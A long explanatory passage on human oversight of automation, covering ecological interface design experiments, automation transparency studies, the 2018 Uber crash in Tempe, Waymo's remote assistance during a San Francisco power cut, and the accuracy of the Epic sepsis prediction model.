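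The temperature rises in the second case because only 7 litres of cold water are really coming in, while the heater supplies enough heat for 10. Each minute, the surplus could warm 3 litres by 30 °C, or all 60 litres by 1.5 °C. But the leak and the drifting gauge still look identical. To tell them apart, the operator needs a second gauge or somebody to look at the tank.

A balance display therefore needs more sensors than a component display, and works less well when they are missing. Reising and Sanderson tested this with a simulated pasteurising plant in *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (2004), and found that having only minimal sensors may make failures harder to diagnose. However, in an air traffic control simulation with sixteen participants, people detected sensor failures better when an ecological display drew the links between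 its levels. They took longer to respond to the computer's advice, apparently because they were using the extra information to check it.

Newer proposals also depend on sensors. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) suggest switches and knobs that move by themselves to match the state of an automated system, and cite Three Mile Island as a reason to build them. However, a switch driven by the command to the relief valve would have moved to "closed" while the valve was still open, just as the light went out. So far the idea exists as early prototypes that have not been evaluated.

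Three Mile Island also shows that designers have to base a display on the right physics. A balance that treated the pressuriser level as a measure of the water in the system would have misled the operators, because steam was raising the level while the system was losing water. The display would have had to allow for boiling, which the plant was meant to avoid.

### What happened when people used it

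Vicente ran the first test for his doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991). He found no earlier experiment that had compared a display built on the abstraction hierarchy with any other kind. Participants, some of whom knew the theory of heat and fluid flow well and some of whom were novices, watched DURESS behave normally, with a fault or at random. They then diagnosed the event and recalled the state of the plant. Vicente took this method from research on expertise, which had found that experts remember meaningful arrangements in their field far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the arrangement is random. A display that fits the way experts understand a plant should help them recall its state. Vicente concluded that the second display gave more support for reasoning about the plant because it better matched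 the experts' understanding. But the participants only watched the plant, so the result does not show that they could have controlled it.

In *Inducing Effective Operator Control through Ecological Interface Design* (1996), Pawlak and Vicente had two groups run the plant for a month, one with the component display and one with the balance display. The groups performed equally well when there was no fault, but the balance display group detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. Participants also did a second task at the same time, to test what kind of mental effort each display demanded. The component display used more verbal capacity and the balance display more spatial capacity. This partly answers the objection that extra graphics are clutter, since the shapes replaced some reasoning in words, though the operator still had work to do. Participants also needed a record of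 how the values had changed, which the balance display lacked.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente ran the longest study and published it in three papers between 1996 and 1998. Six people operated the simulator almost every working day for six months, three with each display. In normal operation, both groups took a similar average time to bring the plant to its targets. But those with the component display were less consistent, and even after months of practice they occasionally took far longer than usual. The advantage of the balance display was again clearest when operators dealt with faults.

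In the third paper, participants who thought about what the balance display showed and explained the plant's behaviour to themselves came to understand it deeply. Those who only reacted to the shapes could run the plant well but understand little. This fits what Endsley and Kiris suspected about passive processing, and it weakens any claim that a good display is enough to prepare an operator. The groups also had only three people each, so even if everyone in one had beaten everyone in the other, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20.

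DURESS is also much simpler than a power station, and the participants were not professional operators. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, blame a shortage of realistic studies for the nuclear industry's reluctance to adopt the method. They tested it with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Burns and colleagues (2008) reported on similar work in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*. Ecological displays improved operators' awareness of the situation during events that no procedure covered, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. When a procedure existed, the displays gave no general advantage and sometimes did worse on a single measure. The theory predicts roughly this result, but most events in a well-run plant have a procedure.

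Van Paassen and colleagues point out that pilots train and qualify on aviation's standard instruments, so designers must at first add a new display to the old ones instead of replacing them. A company may also have to pay for more training, and pilots may have to use a more crowded panel, for some years before the company can remove any of the old instruments.

### Showing what the automation is doing

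An ecological display shows the process, but the operator of a modern plant also has to follow the automatic controllers that act on it. Engineers use "transparency" to mean making those controllers visible, but the word can also mean the opposite. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing into" automation, where the operator can observe its workings, from "seeing through" it, where it runs so smoothly that the operator does not notice it. They class the 737 MAX's MCAS as a deliberate choice of "seeing through".

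The most realistic evidence on letting operators see what automation is doing comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation attached to particular parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action). Crews performed better with these displays. In the third, an automated system carried out whole procedures and had separate displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

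The third experiment changed both the automation and the place where crews had to look for information about it, so we can't tell which change mattered. Placement is a plausible explanation, because in a later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found that results varied with how well designers had integrated the information into the display people were already using for the task. The review covered 17 experiments selected from 1,714 search results; over half were military and only one was nuclear. Overall, transparency improved awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals.

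Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe are more sceptical. They reviewed tests of a model, used in eight of those 17 experiments, that sorts information into three levels: what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. They found that the effects on workload were mostly weak, the effects on awareness were small or absent, and performance did not always improve as the levels increased. The designers had also put different information at the same level, so an average over such experiments may be a poor guide to any one display. The reviewers' caution seems right for control rooms, where there is still little direct evidence.

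More information can even do harm. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) notes that transparency usually helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but in some studies it made no difference, and in others people became more inclined to agree with the automation and made worse decisions. An operator who sees a reason may take it as evidence that the advice is sound. The shape of a mass balance is less likely to have this effect because it comes from measurements of the plant rather than the automation's explanation of its decision.

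The operator also has to be able to act on what the display shows. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 articles on safety-critical systems and concluded that oversight requires the authority and ability to intervene as well as transparency. They searched the literature in 2022 and ran no new experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models from human factors research were of little use for predicting which display would work. They prefer to build prototypes and test them in conditions close to the real job.

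### What remains for a learned system

The method does not transfer directly to the inside of a learned system. The reservoir's operator knows in advance that inflow, outflow and storage must balance, so a missing 3 litres is evidence of a fault. No comparable law governs the numbers inside a learned system, so its designers cannot detect a wrong answer by checking whether those numbers add up.

Ecological interface design can also start from written rules instead of physical laws. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies it to a set of software packages for data analysis. For the plotting package, the equivalent of the plant is a "grammar of graphics", a written set of rules for how the parts of a chart combine. The designer must understand these rules thoroughly before deciding what to show the user. Designers have neither physical laws nor written rules that describe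 a learned system's own workings.

A process run by a learned controller may still have physical laws or limits that a display can show. If a learned controller ran the DURESS heaters, the energy balance would hold however the controller chose its settings, and the operator could see too much heat going in before the water became too hot. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a display that shows pilots the terrain ahead and the steepest climb their aircraft can sustain. A pilot can use it to judge whether a path clears a mountain without knowing how the path was chosen. Designers can also display other limits that they can measure or write down, such as a maximum pressure or the fuel needed to reach an airport.

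Such a display gives the operator grounds to step in but doesn't show why the system made its choice. It works best when the process changes slowly enough for a person to respond and the designers know the limits beforehand. If the controller chooses a safe heater setting for a bad reason, the energy balance will still be normal, and the operator will have no warning until conditions change.

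## Automated cars: the driver who watches and the remote worker who is asked

A car at 45 miles an hour covers 66 feet every second, so a person correcting a learned driving system has far less time than a reservoir operator. Some developers put a driver behind the wheel to watch the road continuously and take over when the system goes wrong. This driver can catch mistakes the system hasn't detected, but people are bad at keeping watch. Other developers leave the driver's seat empty and have the car contact a remote worker when its software can't determine what to do. The remote worker doesn't have to keep watch, but can help only if the car sends a request in time.

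### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the system classified the woman and the path it predicted for her.

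The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

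| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
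| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded the first alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Two positions a moment apart are enough to show that something is moving across a road. The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the software kept treating her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted at first that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

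Uber built in the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

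The lost second probably mattered less than the lost positions. Under Uber's limits, the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits from the start of the emergency would have slowed the car from 43 to about 35 miles an hour at impact, compared with the actual 39. To stop in time under the same limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2 seconds before impact, so the software would have had to predict the woman's path about a second earlier than it did.

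Developers of automated driving systems rely partly on machine learning, and the NTSB expected an unfinished system to make mistakes. But engineers had written the rules that turned uncertain classifications into a bad prediction, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen to a person whose classification kept changing. Uber also knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks, and it had left the operator to deal with them. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had met such pedestrians and been trained to expect them.

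### The operator's part

The operator had to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet, which also showed the route and the car's movement. No alert sounded while the system kept changing its classification of the woman, so the operator would have had to see her and realise without help that the car was not going to stop.

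Phone records showed that the operator's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequence. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

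Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. It said the tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to test more cars. The NTSB agreed that recording had become simpler, but found that the remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. There was also no longer a second person in the car who might notice a hazard, or whose presence might remind the driver to watch.

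Uber had inward-facing cameras but rarely reviewed the video. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The problem therefore went beyond one careless employee. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of a machine that rarely fails, and it is closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem.

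A simpler system could perhaps have done the emergency braking that Uber left to the operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both while its system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in the UK also reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

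There was a case for Uber's arrangement if its operators were ready to intervene. An unfinished system has faults that engineers may find only on real roads, and a person in the car can act at once without a network connection. Needless braking is also dangerous. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed hard braking. But Uber had little evidence that its operators were ready.

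When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds and reports them to a supervisor.

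### Eyes on the obstacle

A camera of this kind would have caught the Tempe operator, but a driver who does watch the road can still fail to step in. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. All six researchers worked at Volvo Cars. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 crashed while looking at the obstacle.

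*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure and the drivers' reactions in more detail. A safety driver in the back seat secretly controlled the car in place of an automated system. The researchers told participants to supervise continuously and to intervene when necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the system couldn't handle. If a driver looked away repeatedly or for too long, the instrument panel displayed a message to watch the road, followed by more insistent reminders if the driver ignored it. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

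The drivers could first see the obstacle from about 11 seconds away, as they came over a crest. The car ahead then hid it until about 3 seconds before they would reach it. Their own car neither braked nor warned them. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). Holding the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier. None of those who crashed braked, and about half never started to steer. Almost all of them said afterwards they had expected the automation to act, despite their instructions.

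The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but a check that measures only these would have missed what went wrong. Victor and colleagues concluded that a driver also has to understand that action is needed. A camera that tracks where drivers are looking can't directly detect that they are waiting for the car to brake.

Eye tracking may still be useful over a longer period. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the preceding half hour, in which 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. A car could use such a pattern to identify a driver at risk before an emergency, although the researchers found the pattern afterwards and did not test it as a warning.

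All 21 drivers who crashed said they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation, while none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. But the drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so crashing may have affected their answers. The conditions were also artificial, with no other traffic and a balloon as the "stationary car". About the same share of drivers hit the balloon car (8 of 30) as hit a garbage bag (13 of 46), which suggests that the bag crashes didn't happen simply because drivers didn't mind hitting a bag.

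*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed when the car asked the driver to take over before the same event. The request made it clear who was now responsible, so the driver did not have to work out that the automation would fail. However, for up to 15 seconds after such a request, drivers looked at the road less than in ordinary driving, so the request has to come early. The system must also be able to recognise its limits in advance. The Tempe car recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

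### Driver monitoring since 2018

The Tempe car was a prototype and a hidden driver simulated the Volvo system, so neither gives a crash rate for cars on sale today. Uber's supervisors occasionally reviewed recordings, whereas some cars now check the driver during the journey and turn off the automation if the driver does not respond. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, after which the car beeped and then made them take over. Another found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off. The check gave these drivers an extra task, and nudging a wheel does not require attention to the traffic.

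People still have difficulty watching automation in newer experiments. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared ordinary driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise. In a simulator, drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Pipkorn warns that simulators may exaggerate such effects, partly because people know they can't be hurt.

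Carmakers argue that sharing control makes driving easier and could prevent crashes caused by human error. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a US government estimate that links 94% of crashes to the driver. This figure doesn't show how many of those crashes automation would prevent, or how many new ones it would cause. Victor and colleagues accepted that supervised automation could work if drivers unmistakably understood that the system was an assistant and they had to lead. Otherwise, they said, designers should build systems that do not rely on the driver at all.

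### How a robotaxi asks for help

In 2019, the NTSB noted that no production vehicle on public roads could drive itself without a person ready to monitor it or take over. By February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. When one of them meets a situation its software can't settle, such as an unusual road closure, the usual process is as follows:

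1. The car sends a question to a remote worker, and may stop while it waits.
2. The worker examines live and recorded views from the cameras and a 3D map of what the sensors have detected, according to TechYes, which cites a Waymo blog post.
3. The worker answers the question or suggests what the car could do.
4. The car's software works out how to proceed and continues to control the steering, brakes and speed.

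Waymo says its remote workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. As an exception, a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles an hour, which is the closest the workers come to remote driving.

Other companies divide control between the vehicle and the remote worker differently. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven operators and found that their safety practices varied widely. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the office that its trucks follow a remote worker's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Tesla acknowledged that its workers sometimes drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. TechYes quotes the company as saying that this is a last resort and lets it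 move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

The developers have a good argument for having the car ask a remote worker for help instead of having a driver watch it. The worker does not spend hours watching an uneventful road, and one worker can serve many cars. Because the car keeps control, a slow connection doesn't affect its steering, and the software can reject advice that would be unsafe to follow. Like Bainbridge's operator who answers an alarm, the worker starts with little sense of what has been happening, but has time to look at the situation if the car has stopped somewhere safe.

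This arrangement would not have helped in Tempe. For several seconds the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path, so it would not have requested help. By the time it detected the danger, a remote worker would not have had time to read a request. A car that can request help must still handle by itself any failure that it doesn't recognise or that develops too quickly for a reply.

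### How many workers for how many cars

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives the most useful public figures. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time, including the incident team. That is about 43 vehicles per worker, or fewer if some of the fleet was off the road. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, which averages about 340 miles of driving per worker on duty each hour.

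These averages don't show how busy the workers are, which also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. Companies refused to disclose the number of remote interventions, which Markey called "a stunning lack of transparency". According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), he urged federal safety officials to investigate. Without the missing figures, outsiders can't judge whether 70 people are enough, either on an ordinary day or in an emergency.

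### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 electricity customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to treat an intersection with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo does not say how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited.

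An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. A company has 20 remote workers on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can give 40 answers a minute. Cars normally send 10 requests a minute. During a power cut they send 60, so the backlog after ten minutes is

(60 − 40) × 10 = 200 cars.

The next car to ask has to wait 200 ÷ 40 = 5 minutes. Small changes in the demand or the speed of the answers make a large difference:

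| Situation | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 40 | About 0 | Very short |
| Power cut | 60 | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, with 45 seconds per answer | 60 | 27 | 333 | 12.5 minutes |
| Power cut, with half the requests | 30 | 40 | About 0 | Very short |

The workers in this example have four times the capacity they need on an ordinary day. If cars asked for help independently, at an average of 10 requests a minute, more than 20 requests would arrive in only about one minute in 600. Requests are not independent during a power cut, because every car in the area has the same reason to ask. The company could employ enough people for such a day, but most of them would have little to do the rest of the year.

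A failure in the city's infrastructure can also slow the answers, because a remote worker needs a connection to receive the camera views. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut affected mobile phone networks too. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. A worker who sees one car's surroundings and answers one car's question may not know which car to free first.

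Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the disruption an "operational management failure". His distinction is fair if the software requested confirmation exactly when its designers intended, but the designers had also decided how often it should do so. Confirmation requests can cause serious problems when hundreds of cars send them, even if a request from one car causes little trouble.

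Stopping was not always safe either. At a later city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, officials reported that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. Stopped cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. City officials and the company agreed that they relied too much on those crews to remove disabled cars. Part of the work had passed from the car to the remote worker, and then to emergency crews who had not agreed to take it on.

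Missy Cummings, the George Mason University engineer who proposed dividing work by uncertainty, saw the episode as a reason to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Senator Markey's office wrote in its report that a car without a safety driver needs far more rigorous remote assistance than one with a person behind the wheel, which could serve as one principle for regulation. A rule could also require companies to show how their service copes when many cars request help at once, since the ratio of workers to cars does not show this.

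Waymo responded by strengthening the software so that its cars would handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the cars now cross dark intersections with fewer requests, Waymo has moved a decision it had shared with remote workers back into the software. This would shorten the queue, as in the last row of the table. But when the software misjudges an intersection and sends no request, no remote worker will have a chance to correct it.

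## Sepsis alerts from a learned model

A nurse or doctor who receives a sepsis alert doesn't know whether it requires any action, and usually it doesn't, whereas a remote worker who receives a robotaxi's question at least knows that a car is waiting for an answer.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes, and different people may record them hours apart. A computer can check every patient's record several times an hour, which no ward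 has the staff to do.

### From a patient's record to an alert

The best-known system is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic Systems. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each item of data by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The second, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's developers began with 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 inputs, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nurses' assessments.

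The model produces an alert as follows:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software reads each patient's data and calculates a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold that the hospital has chosen.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, a message appears in the patient's record. At one hospital that Aquino described in CAP Today, the threshold was 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards.
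4. The clinician opens a set of treatment orders or gives a reason not to. At the same hospital, the clinician could answer that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way.

The model does all the monitoring and weighs all the evidence. The alert gives the clinician the model's conclusion, but the evidence remains scattered through the record and the model's calculation, so the clinician has to reassemble it. In one respect, this is easier than the job Bainbridge described, in which a person checks a computer's decisions without any better basis for judgement, because a clinician can examine the patient and the model can't. But the examination takes time.

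Some of the opacity comes from commercial secrecy. A person can read the weights of a logistic regression, but Epic's model was proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outside researchers had adequately tested it.

### How often an alert is right

The share of alerts that are correct, or positive predictive value, depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have sepsis. Together they give

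positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The top line is the share of all patients whom the model flags correctly. The bottom line adds those it flags wrongly.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from public health surveillance criteria, or from diagnostic codes combined with clinical signs, and counted an alert if the score reached 6. The paper gives the totals, the number of missed cases and the number of alerts, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

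| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore had a sensitivity of 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33% and a specificity of 29,775 ÷ 35,903 = 83%. The prevalence was 6.6%, so the positive predictive value was

(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12.

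Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have received no alert for two thirds of the cases. That count assumes they assessed each patient only once. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the researchers' figure of 109 assessments per case for staff who reassess a patient every time the score exceeds 6, looking for sepsis that will develop within four hours. If an assessment takes ten minutes, that is about 18 hours of work per case, compared with about 80 minutes when each patient is assessed once.

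Many of the correct alerts would also have added little, because all but 183 of the 843 patients had received antibiotics in time. Including false alarms, the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

The low prevalence explains much of this. There were 14 stays without sepsis for every one with it, so even a low false alarm rate produced many false alarms. A far better model, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would still have been wrong in 44% of its alerts at Michigan.

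Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated it with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study Epic disputed, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

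### Moving the threshold

Epic also objected, correctly, that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alerts. But the model missed 67% of cases even at that threshold, and a higher one could only have made it miss more.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases of sepsis. The table below uses invented figures for 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have sepsis, but the middle row is close to what Tuttle and colleagues found for the second version at a threshold of 25.

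| Threshold | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 | 30 | 3,900 | 6% |
| Middle | 180 | 120 | 980 | 16% |
| High | 60 | 240 | 90 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 120 more cases but adds 890 false alerts, or about 7 for each extra case. Lowering it again finds another 90 cases but adds about 32 false alerts for each one. The hospital has to decide whether that is too many, because the model cannot weigh how much earlier treatment helps the patient against what else the staff could have done with the time.

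One hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold, either. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led a test of the second version at four US health systems. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

A single threshold can perform differently across patients, even within the same hospital. With a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. Alerts were correct 14% of the time for the older group and 23% for the younger, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which should have made their alerts more reliable. This happened because the model wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients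 without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

### When no alert comes

Staff may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, but at Michigan it should have reassured them very little. It lowered a patient's chance of having sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%. Patients were free of sepsis in 95% of the stays without an alert, but also in 93% of all stays.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's first version had a sensitivity of only 14.7% in two county emergency departments, where 3,180 encounters with sepsis produced no alert. These figures don't show how often the missing alerts delayed treatment. Experiments on automation bias make harm plausible, but its size is unknown.

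The absence of an alert may be least informative for the patients who most need one. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting suspicions that clinicians already had. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If nobody suspects sepsis, the model has less information, and the absence of an alert may seem to confirm that nothing is wrong.

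A missing alert can also mean that the model has no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, began during this gap. Showing "no score yet" separately from "low score" in the interface would at least prevent staff from confusing the two.

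### What the second version improved

Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters from 2023 to 2025. Each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients and was using it for live alerts, while the first version calculated scores in the background. This allowed the researchers to compare the two on the same patients. They set both to catch 60% of cases:

| | First version | Second version |
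|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the first version scored 0.63 in the 2021 study. The second version was better at every site and every threshold. It typically flagged the cases it caught between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or treatment, so some of its alerts could have given them new information.

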